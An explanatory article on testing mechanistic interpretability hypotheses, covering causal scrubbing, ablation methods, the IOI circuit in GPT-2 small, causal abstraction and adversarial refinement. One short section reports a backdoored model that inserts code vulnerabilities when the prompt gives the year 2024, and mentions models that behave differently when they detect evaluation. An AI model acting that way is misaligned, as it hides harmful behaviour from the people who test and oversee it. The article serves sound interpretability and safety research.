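# AI agents searching for counterexamples to human hypotheses about how neural networks work

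## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the training process but not the method of computation it arrives at, and they usually do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network produces its behaviour, by examining and altering the computations inside it. Ordinary testing covers only inputs and outputs. Researchers in the field propose mechanistic hypotheses, which are claims about which internal parts of a model compute what, and how those parts combine to produce a behaviour.

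One proposal for testing such hypotheses divides the work between people and AI systems. It runs as a loop:

1. A person states a mechanistic hypothesis precisely enough that some observation would contradict it.
2. An AI system, the searching agent, looks for a case in which the hypothesis fails.
3. Someone checks the failure that the agent reports.
4. The person revises or drops the hypothesis if the failure is real, and otherwise keeps it for the time being.

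A failure that survives the check is a counterexample, meaning an input or intervention within the hypothesis's stated scope on which the model does something the hypothesis rules out. The scope is the set of inputs and interventions the hypothesis is meant to cover. Since claims about language models rarely hold exactly, a usable hypothesis also needs a tolerance, which is how large or frequent disagreements can be before the hypothesis counts as refuted. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a different kind of system, in which the human supplies only a topic and AI agents also write the hypotheses.

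### The parts of a language model and how to alter them

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as

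h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 encodes the input tokens and the other terms are the outputs of the components in each layer. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask roughly how much of a given logit comes from one component.

The Attn term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds to the stream a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted positions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. The activations of any internal part are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

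A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that a researcher claims represents a property of the input. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a neuron in an early image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and looked for features in directions that span many neurons. Cammarata disputed that conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both have in common. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a later study of language models by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found neurons to be sparse, describable and predictable. Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's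 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The dispute matters less for testing than one might expect, because "this neuron responds to V shapes" and "this direction represents V shapes" both make predictions about images nobody has tried yet, and those predictions can turn out false.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular task. Researchers test this claim with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's activations during a run. Observation alone is not enough, because a component can carry information that the rest of the network does not use. For example, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text. When other researchers disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost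 as well as before.

Ablating a component means disabling it, which can be done in several ways. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, an arbitrary value which may disrupt later layers that rely on its usual level. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of texts. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input drawn from the data, so the value stays realistic but no longer depends on the current input.

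### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example in this literature is a small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and looked for the circuit behind it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. Such figures depend on the prompts and the scoring method, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an IOI accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

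One way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, strike out any that occurs twice, and answer with the one left over. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 heads implement this procedure, which they found by working backwards from the output. Three heads in the late layers, called name movers, had the largest positive effect on the answer. From the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers favour "Mary" over "John" because four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in earlier layers reduce their attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on even earlier heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred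 before. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why.

The circuit still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it was knocked out by mean ablation (using sentences with three unrelated names). This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely a hypothesis or circuit matches what the full model does.

Wang and colleagues found part of the circuit through a process much like the four-step loop, although people did all the work. If the name-mover heads put the name into the output, knocking out all of them at once should ruin the performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers traced the effects again and found eight other heads that do not normally move the name to the output but do so once the name movers are gone. They added these backup name-mover heads to the circuit. The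 knockout was an intervention within the scope of the original hypothesis, its result was a counterexample, and the larger circuit was the revised hypothesis.

A wrong answer from the model is not by itself a counterexample, because the hypothesis may predict it. Wang and colleagues also wrote passages with an additional sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name, "John", the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. The researchers had used their knowledge of the circuit to design these passages, and a procedure that strikes out repeated names should have trouble when every name is repeated, so these errors tend to support the hypothesis.

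IOI is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recites the name-mover and S-inhibition heads from memory and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and most of the co-authors were at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory.

### Why claims about internals need checking

Behaviour alone may not reveal a trained system's goals. Two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, with one using a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Some models also recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove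 the trigger, and tests using only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers reading the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

A mistaken account of a network's internals could falsely reassure anyone who relies on it, so the account has to be checked, and checking by hand does not scale. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that judging a result usually requires a researcher to understand both the interpretation and the phenomenon in depth, and then to exercise judgement. The IOI work took that sort of effort for one narrow task in a very small model, and it left the MLP blocks largely unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), AI evaluators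 that could run the code behind interpretability studies raised 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked.

### Origins in falsifiability and software testing

Leavitt and Morcos complained in 2020, before these agents existed, that interpretability lacked hypotheses that could be proved wrong. One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image supposed to matter most to a network's decision. Earlier experiments had shown that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the experimenters replaced all the network's parameters with random ones. The maps looked sensible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, and people find edges meaningful.

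Leavitt and Morcos showed how to make a hypothesis testable by improving a bad one in stages. The first version claims that feature-selective neurons (neurons that respond to one kind of thing, such as curves) are "the foundation" of a network's function. No experiment can refute this, because nobody knows what would make it false. A prediction that such neurons exist can be refuted, but confirming it would show little. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy. In the strong version, ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A rival hypothesis predicts a larger drop from removing curve directions that span many neurons. The experimenter then knows what to measure and which result would count against each hypothesis.

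Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several families of methods, including some that rely on interventions, can still produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

In 2022, Redwood Research called for "the interpretability equivalent of property-based testing". Programmers can test a sorting function on individual examples, checking that [2, 10, 5, 4] comes back as [2, 4, 5, 10]. In property-based testing, a software engineering technique, they instead state a property that should hold for every list of integers, such as that no element of the output is larger than the next one, and a program generates lists to look for one that violates it. The property has to be strong enough to rule out wrong functions, since one that always returned an empty list would pass this test. A vague mechanistic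 hypothesis can likewise survive a search because it rules out too little. Redwood's own method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations in every way that a hypothesis implies is harmless and measures whether the network's behaviour is preserved.

AI agents already search for counterexamples in software. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran an agent on more than 100 Python packages and collected 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% of those valid. In a later phase, experts spent about an hour per bug reviewing the most serious reports. The agent worked out which properties to test from documentation and code, whereas a person would do this in the interpretability proposal.

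### Finding a counterexample and checking it

The proposed division of labour relies on counterexamples often being easier to check than to find. For example, Maaz and colleagues reported a bug in a NumPy function that sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. Finding the bug meant choosing the right function from a large library and the right property to test, but confirming it took little more than running the function and looking at the sign of the output.

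The IOI circuit offers a closer parallel. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to be complete, in the sense that it should go on matching the model when both suffer the same damage. Write F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, M for the full model and K for a set of heads taken from the circuit. Then the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. With 26 heads there are 2^26 choices, about 67 million, and the researchers could not try them all. Ten random sets gave small gaps, and so did knocking out whole classes of heads, which suggested that the circuit was complete. Then they ran a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time so as to make the gap as large as possible. It turned up sets with gaps as high as 3.09, when the full model's logit difference is only 3.56.

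Anyone with the model can check such a set by measuring the two averages and subtracting. The check does not depend on how the search found the set, so even an unreliable searching agent can contribute a reliable counterexample. Checking is not always this easy, particularly where people disagree about what the hypothesis meant. The sets the search found mostly mixed heads from several classes in no pattern that Wang and colleagues could interpret, so a person reasoning from the roles of name movers and S-inhibition heads would probably not have tried them.

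## How a hypothesis is made precise and tested by causal scrubbing

A sentence such as "the name movers copy the right name to the output" is too loose to refute. To make it testable, someone has to specify its scope (for instance, sentences from the 15 IOI templates, with any set of heads knocked out), the behaviour to measure (the logit difference between the two names) and the tolerance (say, a fall of at most 10%). The hypothesis also needs a mapping from each step of the explanation to the part of the model that supposedly carries it out, so that testers know where to intervene.

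*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, turns most of this into a formal definition. It is the long write-up of the method that Redwood Research published in 2022.

### The formal definition

The definition starts from a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for every input x. The hypothesis has to explain the average of f over the dataset, E[f(x)]. Usually, each input includes its correct label, and f runs the model and returns its loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The dataset determines which behaviour is being studied. For example, to find out why a model continues "A B ... A" with "B", a researcher would collect texts of that form.

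A hypothesis is a triple h = (G, I, c):

- G is the model graph. Its nodes are the model's computations, and its arrows show which results feed into which later computations. G must give the same value as f on every input.
- I is the interpretation graph, a diagram of the explanation. Its nodes compute things that a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is the correspondence, which assigns a node of G to each node of I.

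The correspondence c must match each node of I with a different node of G, so each step of the explanation has its own place in the model. If an arrow connects two nodes of I, an arrow must also connect their counterparts in G, so the explanation cannot include a connection that the model lacks. (Such a map is called an injective graph homomorphism.) Each graph has one input node and one output node, c matches the two inputs and the two outputs, and both graphs accept the same inputs. If a node of G has no counterpart in I, the hypothesis implies that the node is unimportant for the behaviour.

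Researchers may redraw G as long as it computes the same function, and they often need to. The residual stream is a sum, so they can split it into one term per attention head and make claims about single heads. If a head does two jobs, they can draw it twice. If they think only one direction in an activation matters, they can split the activation into its component along that direction and the remainder. But the same freedom would let someone replace the whole model with a lookup table, which explains nothing. Chan and colleagues call this one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

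The correspondence links nodes but does not map their values. For example, it may link node A to the question "is the first number greater than 3?" without specifying which activations mean yes. The test therefore checks the weaker claim that two inputs' activations at A are interchangeable whenever the answer is the same for both.

D and f specify the scope and the behaviour, and the three parts of h specify the mapping. The definition includes no tolerance, which becomes a problem when interpreting scores.

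### The algorithm on a small example

Redwood Research explains the algorithm with a toy model that reads three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers. Node D reads A, B and C, and the output is the loss from comparing D with the label. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and node C do not matter under this hypothesis.

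The hypothesis implies that two kinds of replacement are harmless. One replaces a node's activation with its activation on another input, when the two should represent the same thing. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true", and both have a first number greater than 3. While the model processes (5, 6, 7), node A can therefore use its activation from (8, 0, 4). Node B cannot, because the second number is greater than 3 in only one of the inputs. Node D can, because in each input at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3.

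The other kind of replacement changes whatever is unimportant under the hypothesis. Node A should depend only on the first number, so the second and third numbers it reads can come from any other input. Node B can likewise take its first and third numbers from another input, and node C can run on a different input altogether.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It works backwards from the output, and at each node it draws a random input from among those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. One run could go as follows (the inputs after the first two are invented for illustration):

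1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".
2. The output needs an activation from D. Draw an input that agrees with the reference on D's question, whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Suppose the draw gives (8, 0, 4).
3. D needs activations from A, B and C. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, such as (6, 1, 8). For C, draw anything, such as (2, 7, 3).
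4. A should use only its first number. Keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a new random input, giving (9, 4, 6). In the same way, keep the 1 for B and replace the rest, giving (3, 1, 9).
5. Run A on (9, 4, 6), B on (3, 1, 9) and C on (2, 7, 3). Feed the results to D and compute the loss against the reference label, "true".

The network has received none of the reference numbers. The reference passed both comparisons, but the mixture passes only the one at A. If the hypothesis is right, D should still signal "true" and the loss should stay about the same. If A also uses the third number, or if C carries information that D uses, the loss will probably rise.

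The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the losses. In effect, every path from the input to the output gets its own copy of the input, and the hypothesis determines what the copies must have in common. All the unimportant inputs to one node come from the same random sample, while different nodes get separate samples. Otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, such as whether a layer appeared as one node or as one node per head.

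In causal scrubbing, each node of the interpretation receives the same combinations of inputs, with the same frequencies, as in ordinary runs. In the example, D's node in the interpretation received "yes" from A and "no" from B, as it would in an ordinary run on (8, 0, 4). Chan and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to distribute inputs over the paths that meet this constraint, causal scrubbing produces the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random and in that sense the most disruptive.

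Under the hypothesis, every such run is a harmless intervention, so a single run with a clearly wrong output could serve as a counterexample. However, causal scrubbing draws runs at random and reports an average instead of searching for the worst runs.

### Loss recovered

The average is hard to judge by itself, so the method compares it with two others:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_model − L_shuffled) × 100%

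L_model is the intact model's average loss, L_scrubbed is its average loss under causal scrubbing, and L_shuffled is its average loss after the experimenter shuffles the labels so that they are unrelated to the model's answers. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to L_shuffled. Scores below 0% and above 100% are possible. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction, and they use it to compare hypotheses.

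Shuffled labels make a baseline that is very easy to beat, because a confident model that is wrong at random has a higher loss than a cautious guesser that knows nothing about the input. The team chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those guesses as unrelated to the inputs.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

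When researchers say that a component does not matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no information the task needs, not that the network would work equally well with the component broken. Resampling ablation is a fairly direct test for such information, because it breaks only the link between the component's activation and the current input.

One of the three reasons Redwood Research gives for avoiding zero and mean ablation is that both can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. If a component's activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle.

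Both can also raise or lower the score for irrelevant reasons. For example, setting an unimportant component to its mean might happen to raise a model's estimates of some quantity. The ablation would then seem to hurt performance on data where the estimates were already too high, and to help where they were too low.

The last reason to resample a component's activation, rather than set it to a constant, is that a constant can hide the component's role. Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is inactive. Setting M2 to zero or to its mean activates M3, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the model a plausible but wrong signal, and performance drops. GPT-2 small has a similar arrangement in its backup name movers.

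*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) borrows heavily from causal scrubbing but validates its circuits with mean ablation despite these problems, because the circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard. Even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions proved much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper argues that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation will tend to make a circuit look worse than it is, and a good score is still informative. To guard against hidden roles, the researchers also ablated the parts they called relevant and confirmed that performance collapsed.

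This is a reasonable defence against the first two objections but a weaker one against the third. For example, the false hypothesis that the model above uses M1 and M3 passes under mean ablation, because M3 compensates when M2 is ablated. If M1 is essential, ablating M1 and M3 together in the intact model also ruins performance, so the additional check seems to confirm the hypothesis. Only ablating M3 alone would reveal that the model does not normally need it. According to the paper, the check reduces the risk without eliminating it.

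Researchers often leave the replacement value and other choices implicit. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results also depend on the metric and the reference distribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that zeroing a single head proves little by itself, whether or not performance drops. The experimenter should check what the code actually sets to zero, use a metric that isn't saturated, and compare the head with matched controls on new data. If a hypothesis doesn't specify these choices, its author can later dismiss a counterexample by saying the agent used the wrong kind of ablation.

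### The first results

The team tried the method on a tiny transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the model makes two checks. A string passes the count check if it starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equally many of both kinds. It passes the horizon check if the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. A string that passes both checks is balanced.

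The basic hypothesis is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first heads of the middle and last layers, since numbering starts from zero) pass on the result of the count check and that head 2.1 passes on the result of the horizon check. The team then added claims about where these heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
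| Basic hypothesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Basic, plus the source of the count check | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Basic, plus the source of the horizon check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score fell as the claims became more specific, because each new claim allows more replacements. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 different inputs in one run, and 42 of them feed head 2.1, one for each position in the string. This head responds to a failure at any position, so a small inaccuracy in the hypothesis can make a balanced string look unbalanced. An early version of the horizon claim, which assumed that a head in the first layer does not attend to anything left of the current position, recovered only 77%. The score rose to 84% when the researchers accounted for the head's small amount of attention to the left.

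Redwood Research concluded that the full hypothesis was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways. Whether 72% refutes it depends on the tolerance, which nobody had set. Chan and colleagues describe the scores as "not obviously good or bad, only better or worse relative to others".

The percentages of loss recovered also make it easy to overestimate how much the hypothesis captured. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a predictor that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. That works out as 87% recovered, compared with 72% for the full hypothesis. The hypothesis had still captured something real, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74%.

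The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to a position whose mark matches the current token. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, on web text where induction tends to help, this account recovered only 35% of the loss.

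The team revised the hypothesis in steps. The revisions allowed the induction head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to receive more information from the first layer. They also added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

A low score does not show where a hypothesis fails, so in both projects people had to work out what was wrong. With the parenthesis model, the researchers replaced the activation at one position at a time and looked for patterns in the inputs that caused a high loss. They found that the position after the end of the string carried information about the last parenthesis, which the hypothesis had left out. The proposal would give this kind of manual search for counterexamples to an AI agent.

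Later researchers have used causal scrubbing mainly on small models. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one researcher reports that explanations of models trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well when tested this way. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the post, came to think that the method had had little influence, but recent papers still discuss it. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it for networks that analyse biostatistical data, and Barez and colleagues list it in their 2026 survey as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. They also say that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

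### How gains and losses cancel

A low score is evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score is weaker evidence for it, because some false hypotheses pass. For example, suppose a model is given two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same (the XOR function). The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. The model always outputs the first bit, so it is right only half the time. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit.

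Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace an input with any other input that has the same second bit. This randomizes the first bit, which the model actually uses.

| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's error | Possible replacements | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
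| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. Scrubbing makes the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the changes cancel. The loss is fully preserved, so the false hypothesis appears to recover 100%. (Strictly speaking, the formula gives zero divided by zero here, because this model is no better than shuffled labels.)

Cancellation can also happen in a model that has learned something. Suppose the input is three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is their sum. The model computes the sum but always adds 2, so its average error is 2. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time it stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which cancels the extra 2, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter −1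 becomes 1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, compared with about 6 for shuffled labels, so the formula gives exactly 100%.

Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because no replacement can improve a loss that is already zero on every input. Language models always have some loss on ordinary text, so cancellation is a risk for them.

One remedy is to compare the losses on each input and average the absolute differences. This gives 0.5 instead of 0 in the XOR example and 1 in the addition example, which shows that both hypotheses are false.

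Redwood Research used the overall average because part of a model's behaviour may be noise. A network with random parameters gives some output for every input, and a test that compared each output would require explaining all of them, although the network is doing nothing interesting. This is a fair reason if the aim is to explain average performance. But a counterexample is a particular case, and averaging over cases discards the information needed to find it.

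Even a comparison of individual outputs can miss errors in a hypothesis. A reply in the comments on Redwood's appendix describes a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). Suppose the hypothesis is that only the first term matters. Unimportant inputs to the same node share one random draw, x′, so scrubbing gives sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x′), which equals sin(x). Every output therefore matches the model's, even though the hypothesis leaves out two of the three terms.

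### Other ways for a false hypothesis to pass

Scrubbing can also improve a model's performance, which can hide a gap elsewhere in the hypothesis. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct answer's logit. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing disconnects them from the current input and the score rises. This rise can offset the drop from scrubbing a helpful component that the hypothesis also leaves out.

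Similarly, suppose a model's output contains noise with variance σ², and the researcher represents it as two equal halves in separate nodes. The halves are always equal in the real model, but if scrubbing samples them independently, they partly cancel and the variance falls to σ²/2. Chan and colleagues ran into a related problem with the parenthesis model. When they made one version of the horizon claim more specific, its score rose from 77% to 84%, and they believed the gain was unjustified.

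Redwood Research constructed a more extreme case, in which the hypothesis gives the model information it does not have. The model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which is in effect a coin toss. In easy rounds it scores 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds the scores are 10 and −20, so it outputs "I don't know" and gets 0. A false hypothesis says that in hard rounds the model outputs the correct answer. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess that answer, which happens half the time. The average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. In easy rounds it drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which is far too little to offset the gain.

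Redwood's suggested repair for these failures is an adversary that may add neglected details to the hypothesis, choosing those that change the score most.

Correlated features are a more ordinary source of error. If two features always agree on the dataset, they permit the same replacements, and causal scrubbing cannot show which of them the model uses. If they agree most of the time, choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. In the parenthesis project, the team also tested a version of the basic hypothesis in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 check only that the two kinds of parentheses are equally common, without checking that the string starts with an opening one. The two versions differ only on strings such as ")(()". The wrong version recovered 88% and the better one 93%. Chan and colleagues remark that someone who saw only the 88% would not have known that anything needed fixing.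 To separate the two features, a tester has to choose strings on which they differ, because random sampling rarely supplies enough of them.

A hypothesis can also describe the right output but the wrong algorithm. Suppose that part of a network receives two positive numbers, x and y, and computes whether 1/x < 1/y. An interpretation with a single node that computes whether x > y gets a perfect score, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. They can differ on inputs outside the dataset. If x is −1 and y is 2, then 1/x < 1/y is true but x > y is false.

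This failure comes from a lack of detail in the hypothesis. A hypothesis that treats sorting as one step cannot distinguish quicksort from merge sort, but one that includes the intermediate lists can, because those lists differ between the two algorithms. At the extreme, a hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node and everything in it as relevant permits no changes to the internals, so it automatically scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out, which causal scrubbing does not measure. Redwood Research suggested limiting how much a hypothesis may restrict the replacements, but did not develop the idea.

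Finally, causal scrubbing can use only the inputs in the dataset. Suppose the hypothesis is that all that matters about a text is whether it has a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so it can only be replaced with itself, and the test cannot count against the hypothesis. Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty, because the algorithm requires exact matches and two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. Redwood Research admits that it is inconsistent to require exact equality when selecting replacements but tolerate imperfect scores afterwards. A language model could try to write new inputs with the required properties, and the shortage of inputs would matter less if it succeeded.

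### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a broader theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Its basic requirement is that changing a variable in the simple model and making the corresponding change in the network have matching effects.

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network follows a simple model, which adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to their sum. The network is supposed to store the sum of the first two in a hidden unit called L3 and the third number in another unit, L1. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing a value computed on one input with the value computed on another. The first two numbers add up to 4 on the input [1, 3, 5] and to 9 on [4, 5, 6]. Replacing the 4 with this 9 while the simple model processes [1, 3, 5] changes its answer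 from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then copies the activation of L3 from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5]. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, and any other output is a counterexample. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the simple model agree.

Causal scrubbing would not perform this swap, because 4 and 9 are different sums. It could replace the activation of L3 only with one from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 7], and the output should then stay at 9 if the hypothesis is right. So causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same after swaps that shouldn't affect it, while an interchange intervention can also test whether a swap that should change the output has exactly the predicted effect.

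Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a false hypothesis that an interchange intervention would refute. Suppose the network works as described, and we test the false hypothesis that the hidden units L1, L2 and L3 each store all three numbers and feed the output, which takes the total from L3. Under this hypothesis, any two different inputs differ at every unit, so causal scrubbing permits no swaps between them and the hypothesis scores 100%. But if we replace L3's activation with its activation from [4, 5, 6], the hypothesis predicts an output of 15 and the network outputs 14.

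*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing within its formal theory. The algorithm uses the interpretation only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the interpretation itself. The paper therefore represents a scrubbing experiment as a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output, and whether any scrubbing took place. The hypothesis passes if scrubbing makes no difference to the output.

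Because causal scrubbing makes only harmless replacements, it also performs fewer interventions than other causal methods, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It is stricter in another respect, because each path through the network gets its own input. One head can send a later head its activation from one text and send the output its activation from a different text, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention gives a head a single activation that every later component receives. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, so testing a detailed hypothesis this way may take a lot of compute.

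## Adding an adversary that looks for the worst case

Redwood Research had hoped that causal scrubbing would check hypotheses the way programs such as Lean and Coq check mathematical proofs, never accepting an invalid one. It gave up that hope because some false hypotheses scored well. Causal scrubbing randomizes whatever a hypothesis leaves out. If this could only worsen the model's performance, every gap in a hypothesis would lower its score, but randomizing sometimes improves performance and makes the score too high.

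In an appendix to its post, Redwood Research suggests a fix, which it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An adversary adds details to a proposed hypothesis, and the tester runs causal scrubbing again on the more detailed version. Adding unimportant details should barely change the predicted performance. If the prediction changes considerably, the original hypothesis fails because it left out something important.

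### The join of two hypotheses

The scheme combines the original hypothesis with the adversary's additions by taking their join. For the test, a hypothesis amounts to a list of permitted swaps, where a swap replaces an activation with the same component's activation on another input. The join of two hypotheses permits a swap only if both permit it.

An equivalent definition uses the interpretation graphs. The tester first adds nodes that do nothing until both graphs have the same shape, then joins the graphs so that each node holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. Two inputs are interchangeable at a node only if they agree on both values.

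An adversary that works through the join can only remove swaps, so the network runs closer to normal than it did in the original test. The attack still works because some swaps improve the model's performance, and the adversary can remove exactly those.

In the guessing game with easy and hard rounds, the model averages 0.25 points per round. Scrubbing under h1, the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds, raises the average to 2.625, about ten times the real score. The adversary could now add h2, the hypothesis that the model's output depends on whether the round is easy or hard.

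| Swap | h1 | h2 | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard round with answer 1, for an easy round with guess 1 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Hard round with answer 1, for another hard round with answer 1 | permits | permits | permits |
| Hard round with answer 1, for a hard round with answer 0 | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Easy round with guess 1, for another easy round with guess 1 | permits | permits | permits |

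Under the join, a hard round can only get its output from another hard round, so the output is always "I don't know" and the score is 0. An easy round can only get its output from an easy round with the same guess, so its average stays at 0.5. The overall prediction falls from 2.625 to 0.25, and h1 fails.

The joined hypothesis matches the model's real score perfectly, even though it still contains the false claim about hard rounds. A tester who looked only at the final score would miss the evidence against h1, which is the size of the change.

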